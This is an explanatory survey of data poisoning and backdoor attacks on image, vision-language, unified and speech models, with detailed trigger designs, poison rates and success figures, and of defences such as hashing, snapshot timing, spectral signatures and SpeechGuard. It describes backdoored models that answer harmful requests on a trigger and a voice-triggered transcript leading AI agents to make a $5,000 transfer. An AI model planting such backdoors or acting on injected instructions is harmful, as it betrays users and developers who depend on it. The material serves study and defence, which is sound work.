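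An attacker needs to poison very few image-text pairs. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* planted a backdoor with 300 poisoned pairs, which made up only 0.01% of the largest dataset of 3 million pairs. Three pairs (0.0001%) were enough to make the model misclassify one chosen image. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

As in fine-tuning, the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability change its weights most. If it assigns equal probability to all 1,024 captions in a batch for a poisoned image, that image adds ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 to the loss, compared with about 0.1 for a pair it matches with 90% confidence. The model also trained on the data 30 times, so even three poisoned pairs produced 90 strong corrections, and there were no clean pairs of the chosen image to counteract them.

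Pairing an image with one caption also links it to other captions about the same thing, because their embeddings are similar. For example, moving an image towards "a basketball on a court" also moves it towards "a photo of a basketball". Using several captions probably helps the attack, since the class name is then the main thing they share.

In the attack that Carlini and colleagues described, the buyer of an expired domain can't write captions, but can find entries whose captions already name the desired class and serve the target image at those addresses. Anyone who looked would notice the mismatch, but nobody checks hundreds of millions of pairs by hand, and many legitimate web captions also describe their images badly.

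### Nightshade

Text-to-image generators also learn from captioned images, and *Nightshade* (2023) attacks what they learn about a single concept. To poison "dog", it takes accurately captioned pictures of dogs and slightly changes their pixels so that the generator's image encoder maps them to the features of cats. This again uses feature collision. The generator learns to associate the word "dog" with those features, and with enough poisoned images it draws cats when users ask for dogs.

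Fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt the output for a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a large open image generator. So few can work because only a small share of the model's hundreds of millions of training images relates to any particular concept, and the poisoned images have to counteract only that share. The damage also spreads to related words. Poisoning "dog" affects "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", because the generator represents words with similar meanings in similar ways.

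*Nightshade*'s stated purpose is to push AI developers towards paying for training images. The paper's acknowledgements include 16 artists by name, among them Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, who were suing makers of image generators at the time. The team released the method as a free tool in January 2024, and people downloaded it about 250,000 times in the first five days. The download count doesn't measure how many treated pictures reached a training set, and there is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator.

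Developers can also counter poisoned images. In 2025, academic researchers presented LightShed, a program that recognises images treated with Nightshade and removes most of the change. An artist can't update a picture that a crawler has already copied, so later improvements in removal tools also work on old poisoned images. Changing how the generator trains might help too, but there is less evidence for that.

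### Protecting photos and text with poison

Private individuals have a similar reason to poison their own pictures. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who collects a person's photos from social media, captions them with the person's name, and uses them to fine-tune a model that answers questions about images. Anyone could then show the model a new photo of that person and ask who it is. Similar captions could teach the model who the person's partner is or what car they own.

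The proposed protection changes each photo before its owner posts it, with an ε of 8. It pushes the photo's embedding, *z*, towards its opposite, −*z*. Fine-tuning on the altered photos then links the person's name to embeddings that ordinary photos of them don't have. The table shows how often a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, identified people in new photos.

| Share of photos protected | General request to describe the photo | Direct question about the person |
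|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 7.2% |

The protection works well only when it covers every photo, and most people have years of unprotected pictures online. It also weakens if the collector cleans the photos first. With all photos protected, identification on general requests rose from 2.1% to 24.4% after heavy JPEG compression, 28.2% after noise removal with a diffusion model, and 32.4% after blurring, all still far below 94%. After blurring, though, the model tended to repeat what it had memorised regardless of what the photo showed. A more basic problem is that Miao and colleagues calculated the protection separately for each model they tested, but a real owner wouldn't know which model the collector planned to use.

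Text owners can't change words by tiny amounts, as image owners can with pixels. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, therefore used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the previous section, to train a language model to rewrite a dataset's questions while leaving the answers unchanged. The reward for a rewrite was higher the worse a stand-in model performed after fine-tuning on it, and lower if the rewrite strayed from the original meaning or read unnaturally.

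Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the rewritten text instead of the original lowered its scores by an average of 17.7 percentage points across six datasets. Two datasets account for three quarters of the drop. Scores on a set of school science questions fell from 91.9% to 37.7%, below the 78.7% the model got without fine-tuning, and scores on medical exam questions fell by 26.1 points. Scores on competition maths and reading comprehension fell by 4 to 6 points.

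Unlike the photo protection, TextCloak worked when it covered only a small part of the data. With 20% of the science questions rewritten and the rest clean, the fine-tuned model scored 49.2%. The methods probably differ in this way because they have different aims. Clean photos still show the model what the person looks like, however many altered ones are added. The rewritten questions seem to damage the model's general ability to answer, and the clean questions don't repair it. Of the countermeasures Zhao and colleagues tried, adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered inputs, recovered the most performance.

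A developer would easily notice if fine-tuning made a model worse. An ordinary attacker would then have failed, but a data owner may be happy for the developer to throw the data away.

### Models that answer questions about images

Models such as LLaVA have three parts. An image encoder turns the image into embeddings, a small network called a projector translates them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers usually fine-tune these models on images paired with questions, answers or captions, so an attacker can poison the image, the text or both.

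Xu, Yao and colleagues' *Shadowcast* (2024) was an early attack on vision-language models that hid the poison in the image. It paired slightly altered pictures with fluent, plausible text, so that a model trained on them would misidentify a public figure or describe junk food as healthy. The attack needs no trigger, because the model gives the false description when shown ordinary photos of the chosen subject.

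In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (May 2026) describe an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the images in an existing dataset, leaving every caption as it was. They don't count Shadowcast as clean-label under this stricter standard, because its attacker also writes the text. The broader definition used here requires only that the text look right to a reader, so it includes Shadowcast.

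In their main test, the poisoned model should say "dog" instead of "person" when an image contains the trigger. The trigger is a faint pattern, calculated once and added to any picture, that makes CLIP match images to their captions less well. To make a poisoned sample, Guo and colleagues have a diffusion model redraw the most important part of a clean image. A diffusion model builds a picture by removing noise step by step. At each step, they add two nudges to its usual direction *s*:

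*s*′ = *s* + λ_I ∇S_I + λ_T ∇S_T

S_I measures how similar the picture's CLIP embedding is to that of an image containing the trigger, and S_T measures how similar it is to the embedding of that image's text. The two λ factors set the strength of each nudge. For this payload, the captions of the redrawn pictures presumably already mention dogs. The pictures still look natural and match their captions, but they carry features of the trigger.

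The attack succeeded 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B when 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and nearly 80% of the time at 4%. At 5%, its success rates for captions ranged from 84% to 88% across four models. Older clean-label attacks, designed for image classifiers, succeeded only 7% to 15% of the time on the same task.

Guo and colleagues counted a success whenever the target word appeared in the output, so a correct caption containing that word, such as one for a photo of someone walking a dog, would count. They also give no rate for unpoisoned models shown the same triggered images. The trigger is designed to disrupt image recognition, so it may cause some errors without any poison. The low scores of the older attacks suggest that accidental successes are rare, but those attacks used their own triggers. Poisoning also made LLaVA's captions for clean images somewhat worse, lowering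 a standard caption score from 131 to 121.

The comparison with Shadowcast, which scored 58% on LLaVA in these tests, is harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues tested it as a backdoor with a trigger. Xu and colleagues did not design it for that use.

### Where the backdoor sits

*ProjLens* (2026) examined what a backdoor changes inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers froze the image encoder and the language model and fine-tuned only the projector, with one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones. They planted four backdoors in separate models:

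| Trigger | Payload | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | Refusing to answer | 91.8% |
| Coloured patch in a fixed place | An extra sentence after the answer | 98.3% |
| Icon in a random place | Caption for a different image | 97.0% |
| Oil-painting style | Answering harmful requests | 82.0% |

Training the projector alone is thus enough to plant a backdoor. The experiment doesn't show whether backdoors are usually located there, because the projector was the only part trained. If a developer also trains the language model, the backdoor might be in either part or spread across both.

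BadNets developed filters that responded specifically to the trigger, but *ProjLens* found no trigger-specific neurons in the projector. For the refusal backdoor, neurons were active about as often and as strongly on triggered images as on clean ones. No single direction dominated the total change in the weights either.

The researchers then split the weight changes into components and removed the largest one from a single layer. With the refusal backdoor, correct answers on triggered images rose from 6.0% to 65.6%, almost the 66.7% that the model scored on clean images. With the jailbreak backdoor, harmless answers rose from 28.9% to 86.9%. With the other two backdoors, the caption score for the hijacked image rose from 0.18 to only 0.39, compared with 0.95 on clean images, and the score for the extra sentence did not improve. The claim that a backdoor occupies a few components of the weights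 therefore has good support for two of the four payloads.

*ProjLens* also proposes how the trigger works. Fine-tuning shifted the embeddings of all images in nearly the same direction, whether or not they contained the trigger. For the refusal backdoor, this direction corresponded to the start of a refusal, such as "I" and "m" from "I'm". How far each part of an image moved depended on the strength of its features, with a correlation above 0.95. The trigger changes the strength of some features, and the researchers argue that this moves the image far enough to activate the payload.

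If this is right, a backdoor also affects the model on clean images, but less strongly. On clean images, a normalised score for how likely the model was to produce the refusal text rose from 13.3% to 50.9%, even though the model still answered normally. However, a developer would need to already know the payload to measure this score.

Not every trigger worked. When the researchers used a small patch to plant the refusal backdoor, it succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and a small area of noise reached 7.7%. A classifier trained to detect the patch in the projector's output also mostly failed. The image encoder was frozen, so it may not have passed on enough information about such a small mark.

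### One trigger, two outputs

Newer unified models use a single network to generate both text and images, one token at a time. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) showed that a trigger in a text prompt can corrupt both kinds of output. For example, a user might ask for a picture of a bus shelter in a prompt that happens to contain the trigger, a common adjective. The model then draws a shelter with a certain logo on its poster and adds a message promoting the brand.

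The attack uses two kinds of poisoned training pair. One links a prompt containing the trigger to an image with the planted symbol, and the other links that image to the planted text. No training example links the trigger to the text directly. But when the model is in use, everything it generates becomes part of the input for what it generates next, so once the trigger has made it draw the symbol, the symbol triggers the text.

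Braun and colleagues tested whether this chain was necessary by linking the trigger directly to the text. For the rainbow-flag payload, joint success fell from 90.3% to 22.7% on Janus-Pro, one of the two models they tested. They suggest that the trigger's influence fades while the model generates the image in between.

In the main tests, 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning pairs were poisoned. An attack counted as successful only if another AI model, Gemini, detected the planted symbol in the image and the text contained a planted keyword. Outputs from models fine-tuned only on clean data never met both conditions.

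| Planted symbol | Janus-Pro | Liquid | Liquid, with pairs trained in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow flag | 90.3% | 48.4% | 0.0% |
| Anarchy symbol | 78.8% | 57.2% | 2.4% |
| Pear logo | 20.3% | 28.3% | 7.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 63.1% is the average for Janus-Pro, while the average for Liquid is about 45%. Human judges might also have counted fewer successes. In a related test without the text payload, Gemini detected the rainbow flag in 86% of Janus-Pro's triggered images, but people were sure of it in only 67%.

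The last column of the table shows a simple countermeasure, which is to train on every image-text pair in both directions. Developers of unified models often use some pairs only to teach drawing from text and others only to teach describing images. With training in both directions, the model sees the poisoned image with two different texts, the original prompt and the planted message, and so gets conflicting examples of which text should follow it. This breaks the link from image to text, but Braun and colleagues note that it doesn't remove a backdoor that affects only the image.

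### Comparing the poison rates

These attacks used poison rates from less than a thousandth of one per cent to about 10%:

| Attack | Poison | What the model trained on | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 images (0.00025%) | 408 million image-caption pairs | A chosen image gets the attacker's label | 60% |
| Geiping and colleagues | About 640 images (0.05%) | ImageNet, from scratch | A chosen image gets the attacker's label | 80% |
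| Shafahi and colleagues | 1 image (0.06%) | 1,801 images, last layer only | A chosen image gets the attacker's label | 100% |
| Braun and colleagues | 100 pairs (1%) | 10,000 pairs | Planted symbol and planted keyword both appear | 20–90% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2% | Captioned images, fine-tuning | The word "dog" appears | 60% |
| *ProjLens* | About 10% | Fine-tuning, projector only | The payload appears | 82–98% |

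One attack poisoned 2% of LLaVA's training data and another poisoned 0.00025% of CLIP's, both with a 60% success rate, but this 8,000-fold difference doesn't measure how hard the two models are to poison relative to each other. The percentages depend on the size of the dataset, and a thousand images would be 2% of a fine-tuning set of 50,000. The first three attacks only had to change the label of one image chosen in advance, while the last three had to work on any input with the trigger. The attacks also measured success differently, some by the model's top label and others by whether a word appeared anywhere in a caption.

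The poisoning rates also aren't all minimums. *ProjLens* used about 10% to get strong backdoors to study, so its figure doesn't contradict the finding that 2% is often enough on the same model. It also altered the text in its poisoned samples, which makes a backdoor easier to plant than when every caption has to stay the same.

Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons across studies. Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching and feature collision on the same data with the same share of poison, and gradient matching clearly worked better on deep networks trained from scratch. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* tested two attacks on the same kind of model and the same 3 million pairs. The backdoor took 300 poisoned pairs, while the attack on a single image took three.

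## How does poisoning work through audio?

An audio trigger may have to cross a room and pass through a cheap microphone before it reaches the model. Whether it still works depends partly on how the model represents sound.

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, usually 16,000 a second for speech. Many speech models don't use this list directly. In a common method, used by Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, a program cuts the recording into short frames and calculates how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It then adds up the energy in bands spaced along the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

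mel(*f*) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + *f*/700)

On this scale, the step from 100 to 200 Hz is about nine times as large as the step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz, so the features describe low frequencies in more detail. Finally, the program compresses the bands into a few numbers per frame. Newer models such as HuBERT and WavLM learn their own features from large amounts of unlabelled speech.

The attacker can add a sound to the recording or change the voice itself. Either way, the trigger has to change the audio features in a consistent way.

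### Added sounds

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and Conti (2021) poisoned audio with a tone too high for people to hear. Poisoning less than 1% of the training data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

Xin and colleagues used triggers that people hear but ignore. They mixed rain, a whistle or a bird call into one-second recordings of ten spoken commands and changed the labels. With 5% of the data poisoned, the triggers worked 96–100% of the time on two small models, and with 2% they still worked over 90% of the time. When the labels were left correct, it took about 1,000 poisoned clips (5%) to pass 90% on one model and more on the other.

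With a trigger like rain, the attacker doesn't have to be present, but the backdoor may also activate by accident and be discovered. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, reduced this risk by combining two sounds. A beep followed by a bark raised a model's word error rate from 11.4% to 81.9%, while the same sounds in reverse order raised it only to 12.5%.

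In one audio attack, the attacker downloads a public speech model and trains it further, so that any recording with the trigger produces nearly the same features whatever the speaker says. Other developers then build on the altered model. This isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacker changes the model's weights. With a siren as the trigger, performance dropped sharply on all nine tasks tested, including transcription, speaker identification and emotion recognition.

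Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, used a snippet of synthetic speech about a tenth as long as an average recording as the trigger. They added it to existing recordings, at a point most of the way through each one, and relabelled them "angry". They tested four speech models on Arabic, French, Mandarin and English data.

The paper's abstract describes the poison rates as low, but its main comparison uses 60%. At that rate, attack success across the four models averages 96% on the Arabic data, 79% on the English, 75% on the French and 47% on the Mandarin. For the last three, the paper's text gives averages four to six points higher than its table does. The success rates count every triggered test clip that the model labels "angry", including clips that really are angry. The Arabic dataset has only three emotions, so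 even an unpoisoned model would score about a third if the emotions were equally common.

More poison made the attack stronger but easier to detect. Averaged over poison rates up to 60%, clean accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 87.0% for unpoisoned models. One model lost 9.5 percentage points on the English data. Poisoning all of the English training clips raised the attack's success rate above 90% but cut clean accuracy to 22–29%, a drop that any ordinary test would reveal. Even to reach a 60% poison rate, an attacker would probably have to publish a whole dataset.

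### Voices as triggers

A trigger can also be a quality of the voice. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned audio language models, which take speech as input and reply in text, to answer harmful requests when the recording had a particular emotion, speaking speed or volume. Emotion and speed worked over 95% of the time with only 3% of the data poisoned. Volume hardly worked, perhaps because speech models learn to handle loud and quiet recordings.

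*SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a speech generator to produce poisoned clips with a chosen timbre (the character of a voice) or emotion. It planted several triggers in each model, with success rates above 99% from about 80 to 130 poisoned clips per trigger. But this required the attacker to control how training balanced the clean and poisoned examples. With ordinary training, each trigger needed 200 to 350 clips and success fell to 96–99%. The test clips came from the same generator, so it is unclear whether a real person's angry voice would activate the backdoor.

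Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, avoided that problem by testing on real recordings. Their trigger is one person's voice. Whenever that person speaks, the model outputs a fixed phrase instead of the transcript. The attacker needs only two minutes of the target's real speech, which the researchers supplemented with 18 minutes of cloned speech.

For one well-known actor, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of new recordings with OpenAI's Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. It activated on at most 1.7% of clips from other speakers. Success rates for four other actors on Whisper were much lower, between 50% and 68%.

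The payload can also be more harmful than a fixed phrase. In another test, Whisper added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 93.2% of the first actor's transcripts. AI agents that received these transcripts made the transfer 48–82% of the time, depending on the agent. Someone who read the transcript might notice the request but couldn't tell that a voice had caused it.

Krčo and colleagues assume an attacker who controls fine-tuning, and they first trained the model to tell speakers apart. For the fixed phrase, training only on relabelled clips without this step worked about as well, although it made ordinary transcription worse. An attacker who can only supply data might therefore manage a simple version of the attack, but the researchers repeated the poisoned clips 12 times in the training set, which such an attacker might not be able to do.

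### Playback, resampling and compression

Researchers usually add triggers to audio files with software, which is easier than playing them in a room. The tests that do play triggers in a real room are small, and some of the other tests only simulate a room.

| Trigger | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 kHz tone | Played from a phone a few metres away | Worked |
| 21 kHz tone | Speech sampled at 16 kHz | 2–15% success |
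| Cicadas | Recorded live along with speech | Success stayed high |
| Siren | Played from a loudspeaker one metre away | 81–83% word error rate, against 99.9% for files |
| One person's voice | Simulated background noise | 81% success, against 90% without it |
| One person's voice | Simulated echo | 84% success |
| One person's voice | Telephone frequencies only | 53% success |
| Generated timbre or emotion | Digital files only | Over 99% success |

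The high tone fails in audio sampled at 16 kHz because a recording can hold only frequencies up to half its sampling rate. That limit is 8 kHz for 16 kHz audio and 22.05 kHz, just above the tone, for 44.1 kHz audio. Xin and colleagues give this explanation for the tone's failure on spoken commands, although their description of the datasets swaps the two sampling rates. Many speech models work at 16 kHz, so the attack is much less practical than its 100% success rate suggests.

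Another attack avoids this limit because its trigger is ultrasonic in the room but not in the recording. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) describes how Zheng and colleagues trained a model on the sounds a microphone records when it picks up certain ultrasonic signals.

In the siren test, Yun and colleagues made the siren about as loud as the speech. The siren also raised an unpoisoned model's word error rate from 15% to 25%, so the backdoor doesn't account for all the errors. Krčo and colleagues' telephone result is very uncertain because success varied greatly among the three training runs.

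There is little evidence on whether lossy compression such as MP3 removes audio triggers. A compressor that discards inaudible sound would probably remove a 21 kHz tone but leave a siren mostly intact. Compression may also help an attacker, since Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that uses compression as the trigger.

### Which component carries the backdoor?

Like the image models described earlier, a speech language model usually has three parts: an audio encoder, a connector (equivalent to the projector) and a language model. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested which of these parts can learn a backdoor and pass it on.

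Their trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, as loud as the speech. They used software to add it at a random point. They attacked four tasks in separate training runs, using WavLM as the main encoder with a 1.1-billion-parameter language model.

| Task | Poison rate | Attacker's answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 5% | A fixed sentence | 99.2% |
| Emotion | 7.5% | "Angry" | 93.7% |
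| Gender | 7.5% | "Female" | 94.4% |
| Age | 7.5% | 25 | 94.2% |

A transcription counted as a success only if it matched the attacker's sentence exactly. For this task, the click had to repeat throughout the recording because one click affected only the words near it. Three other encoders were also vulnerable, though the success rate on the age task fell to 51.8% with wav2vec 2.0.

Fortier and colleagues then varied which parts of the model they trained on poisoned data and froze the rest in a clean state. For the last three rows of the next table, they took one part from a fully poisoned model, froze it, and trained the other two on clean data.

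| Set-up | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All parts trained on poison | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| All except the encoder | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| All except the connector | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| All except the language model | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector reused | 0.0% | 19.1% |
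| Poisoned language model reused | 0.0% | 17.2% |

The encoder learns the backdoor best when trained alone, but the connector and language model can learn it together even if the encoder stays clean. Keeping the poison away from one part therefore doesn't protect the model. The connector alone can carry a fairly strong backdoor, which fits *ProjLens*' finding that training only the projector was enough to plant one in an image model. The language model's low scores may be partly due to the set-up, because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the original weights frozen.

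Reusing a poisoned part is much less dangerous. Only the emotion backdoor in the encoder clearly survived. The transcription backdoor disappeared completely, and the gender and age backdoors failed in a reused encoder. Some of the 17–19% in the last two rows is probably ordinary error, since these models mislabelled 31–47% of clean clips.

To see where the backdoor disappeared, Fortier and colleagues compared the features of each clip with and without the click. In the transcription model, the features of the two versions were clearly different after the poisoned encoder but almost identical after the cleanly trained connector. In the emotion model, some of the difference remained. They suggest that clean training easily corrects a wrong transcript, while "angry" is often a plausible label for an ambiguous voice.

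Yun and colleagues' altered encoders did much more damage after clean training, probably because their attack removes information instead of teaching one particular answer. A later component can learn to ignore an odd signal, but it can't recover words that the features no longer contain. However, retraining the whole model on at least 80 hours of labelled speech brought the word error rate with the siren below 20%.

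The component study also tried to find the poisoned clips by sorting the encoder's features into two groups. This failed on all four tasks, mostly because the clips split by the speaker's gender instead. With four groups, the poisoned clips did end up together in one group, but a defender wouldn't know in advance how many groups to use or which one to remove.

### SpeechGuard

A defender can also check each recording for a trigger when it reaches the finished model. Xin and Lv's *SpeechGuard* (2024) does this in two steps. It first mixes the recording with 100 other sounds, one at a time, and runs each mixture through the model. An ordinary command becomes hard to recognise, so the model's answers become uncertain, but if the recording contains a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer.

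SpeechGuard measures this uncertainty with the average entropy over *N* mixtures:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ_n Σ_i *p*_{n,i} log₂ *p*_{n,i}

Here *p*_{n,i} is the probability the model gives to word *i* for mixture *n*. With ten possible words, *H* is 0 if the model is always certain and about 3.3 if every word is always equally likely. SpeechGuard flags a recording when *H* falls below a threshold set with clean speech. It also adjusts the loudness of each added sound to the recording so that the sound doesn't drown out quiet speech.

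In the second step, SpeechGuard tries to repair the flagged recording. A small neural network marks which frequencies at which moments belong to the trigger, and SpeechGuard removes them before the model labels the recording again. To train this network, the defender must match flagged recordings with clean ones of the same word, which may be difficult when the model has labelled the flagged ones wrongly.

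Xin and Lv tested SpeechGuard on two small models, two sets of ten spoken words and three triggers, with 1% of the training data poisoned. When set to flag 1% of clean recordings, it missed between 0% and 16.1% of triggered ones. When set to flag 5% of clean recordings, it missed at most 10%. Removing the trigger cut attack success from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. The models then recognised the correct word in 86–95% of recordings when the trigger was an everyday sound or a tone, but in only 61–87% when it was random noise, which overlaps more with speech.

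Xin and Lv call their 6 kHz tone ultrasonic, but people can hear it, so the test doesn't cover inaudible triggers. They also didn't test voice qualities or playback in a room. Removing a voice trigger would be especially hard, because the trigger is part of the speech that the model needs to recognise.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, argue that checks like SpeechGuard's miss triggers that transform a whole recording, because these may not overpower other sounds. Their detector also makes small changes to a recording that leave its meaning intact, and looks for answers that change too easily. Its equal error rate, where the rates of missed triggers and false alarms are the same, averaged 4.5% across seven attacks. The detector needs only the model's answers and also worked on sounds played through the air.

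Disguising every speaker's voice before transcription is a more direct defence against a voice trigger. When Krčo and colleagues tried this, attack success fell to 13% or less, but it returned to 53–99% when the attacker had included disguised recordings in the poisoned data. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech nearly eliminated the backdoor in Whisper. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes sound, images and text, fine-tuning on one of the clean datasets reduced average attack success only from 46% to 32%.

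### Where there is less evidence

In these experiments, researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, trained small models on poisoned datasets, or altered finished weights. None planted a few hundred clips in a web-scale audio collection and tracked their effect through pre-training, so the 250-document result for text can't yet be assumed to hold for audio. Researchers seem to have studied voice generators less than speech recognisers, although Huang and colleagues cite *BadTTS*, a 2024 study of backdoors in text-to-speech models.

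The evidence is also narrow for models trained jointly on sound, images and text. Lin and colleagues attacked two such models, MiniCPM-o and Qwen2.5-Omni, but only with triggers in speech and payloads in text. Their results don't show whether a sound could change how a model describes a picture, or whether poisoned images could affect how it interprets sound.

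## Can poisoned data be found before training?

Removing a bad file from a dataset takes much less work than retraining a model that has already learned from it. Data-level defences inspect, filter or rewrite training data before training begins. Some check where each file came from, and others look for signs of poison in the content.

### Checking the source

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one pixel of an image changes the code. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash for every image, users can discard any file that no longer matches. This stops the attack in which the buyer of an expired domain swaps the images, but it also discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of a dataset with 3.3 million captioned images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. The researchers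 found no sign of an attack, so most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

Perceptual hashes tolerate small edits and would keep more of these images, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until it passes the check. Hashes also give no protection if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but nearly all third-party download scripts for those datasets ignored them.

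For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest saving articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't time an edit to just before the snapshot. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, so a malicious edit would be live for roughly a tenth of the 24 hours, and about 10% of such edits would end up in the snapshot. They estimated that only 6.5% of well-timed edits get in under the existing system. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the change would help, because the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious lower bound, while the 10% comes from a rough average.

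It may be better to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, so the snapshot would contain a fifth as much vandalism.

Common Crawl has no trusted original version and no moderators, so neither method works there. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if many websites carry the same pair. But someone who controls many websites could post the same poisoned pair on all of them, and the Pravda network already has about 150 sites.

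*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes three ways to deal with poisoned comments, but doesn't test them. Developers could strip comments out or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat new comments as suspicious. The last method would also flag many honest comments, since people usually comment after a page goes up. In the study, 85.2% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, a publishing program, so stricter default settings in WordPress might achieve more than any one AI developer could.

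| Defence | Attack it stops or hinders | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A hash for each file | Swapping images on an expired domain | Poison the image before the publisher records its hash |
| Random or delayed snapshots | Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Make edits that volunteers don't notice |
| Separate treatment of comments | Posting on other people's pages | Publish a website |
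| Comparing crawls | Adding text to existing pages | Comment before the first crawl |

### Looking for a hidden group

Statistical filters ignore the source and look for samples that differ from the rest. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, they record R(*x*_i), the features the network calculates for image *i* near its last layer, and subtract the class average R̄. They then find *v*, the direction in which these centred features vary most, known as the top singular direction. Each image's score is

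τ_i = ((R(*x*_i) − R̄) · *v*)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

To see why *v* tends to point towards the poison, suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average features of the poisoned and clean images. The variance of the whole class along any direction *u* of length 1 is

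(1 − ε) · var_clean(*u*) + ε · var_poisoned(*u*) + ε(1 − ε)(Δ · *u*)²

The last term is largest when *u* points along Δ. If the gap between the groups is wide enough, this term outweighs the others, so *v* lies close to Δ and the poisoned images get high scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. When 5% of the class is poisoned, the gap has to be about 11σ. When 0.05% is poisoned, it has to be about 110σ. The filter may work with smaller gaps than the proof requires, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

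The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with 250 or 500 mislabelled images in a class of 5,000. It usually removed all but a few of them, though in one run it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a network trained without poison. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, because training makes the trigger stand out. The defender therefore has to train a model on the suspect data first, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for pre-training a large language model.

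Activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*) has the same drawback. It reduces the network's last-layer features to ten numbers per sample and splits each class into two groups. Even a clean class is split, so the defender must decide whether one group is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious group and see how it labelled the samples left out. The new network gave most clean samples their original label, but usually gave poisoned samples the label of the class they came from.

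The method separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, the trigger was among the most common words in the smaller group of 479 texts. But 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned in these tests, far more than in most of the attacks described so far. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clustering separates the groups poorly when the trigger is as subtle as one pixel.

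Neither filter works well against clean-label poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones with correct labels and no visible trigger. The filter flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of them was poisoned, even though the researchers had already narrowed the search to the right class. Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of computer code, but this also requires training a model on the suspect data first.

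### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. Even if the filter catches all 250, only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, because it also flags about a million clean ones. Checking every flagged document for one minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

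A developer can delete everything the filter flags and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. Whether the attack still works then depends on the filter's recall, the share of poisoned documents it catches. False alarms matter more to a developer who wants to know whether anyone attacked the data.

If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and the attacker plants 1,000, the filter has to catch more than 750, a recall of just over 75%. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents worked and 100 failed, so a cautious developer would want to leave no more than 100 in the training data.

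| Documents planted | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 | Recall needed to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Just over 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Just over 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | Just over 99.75% | 99.9% |

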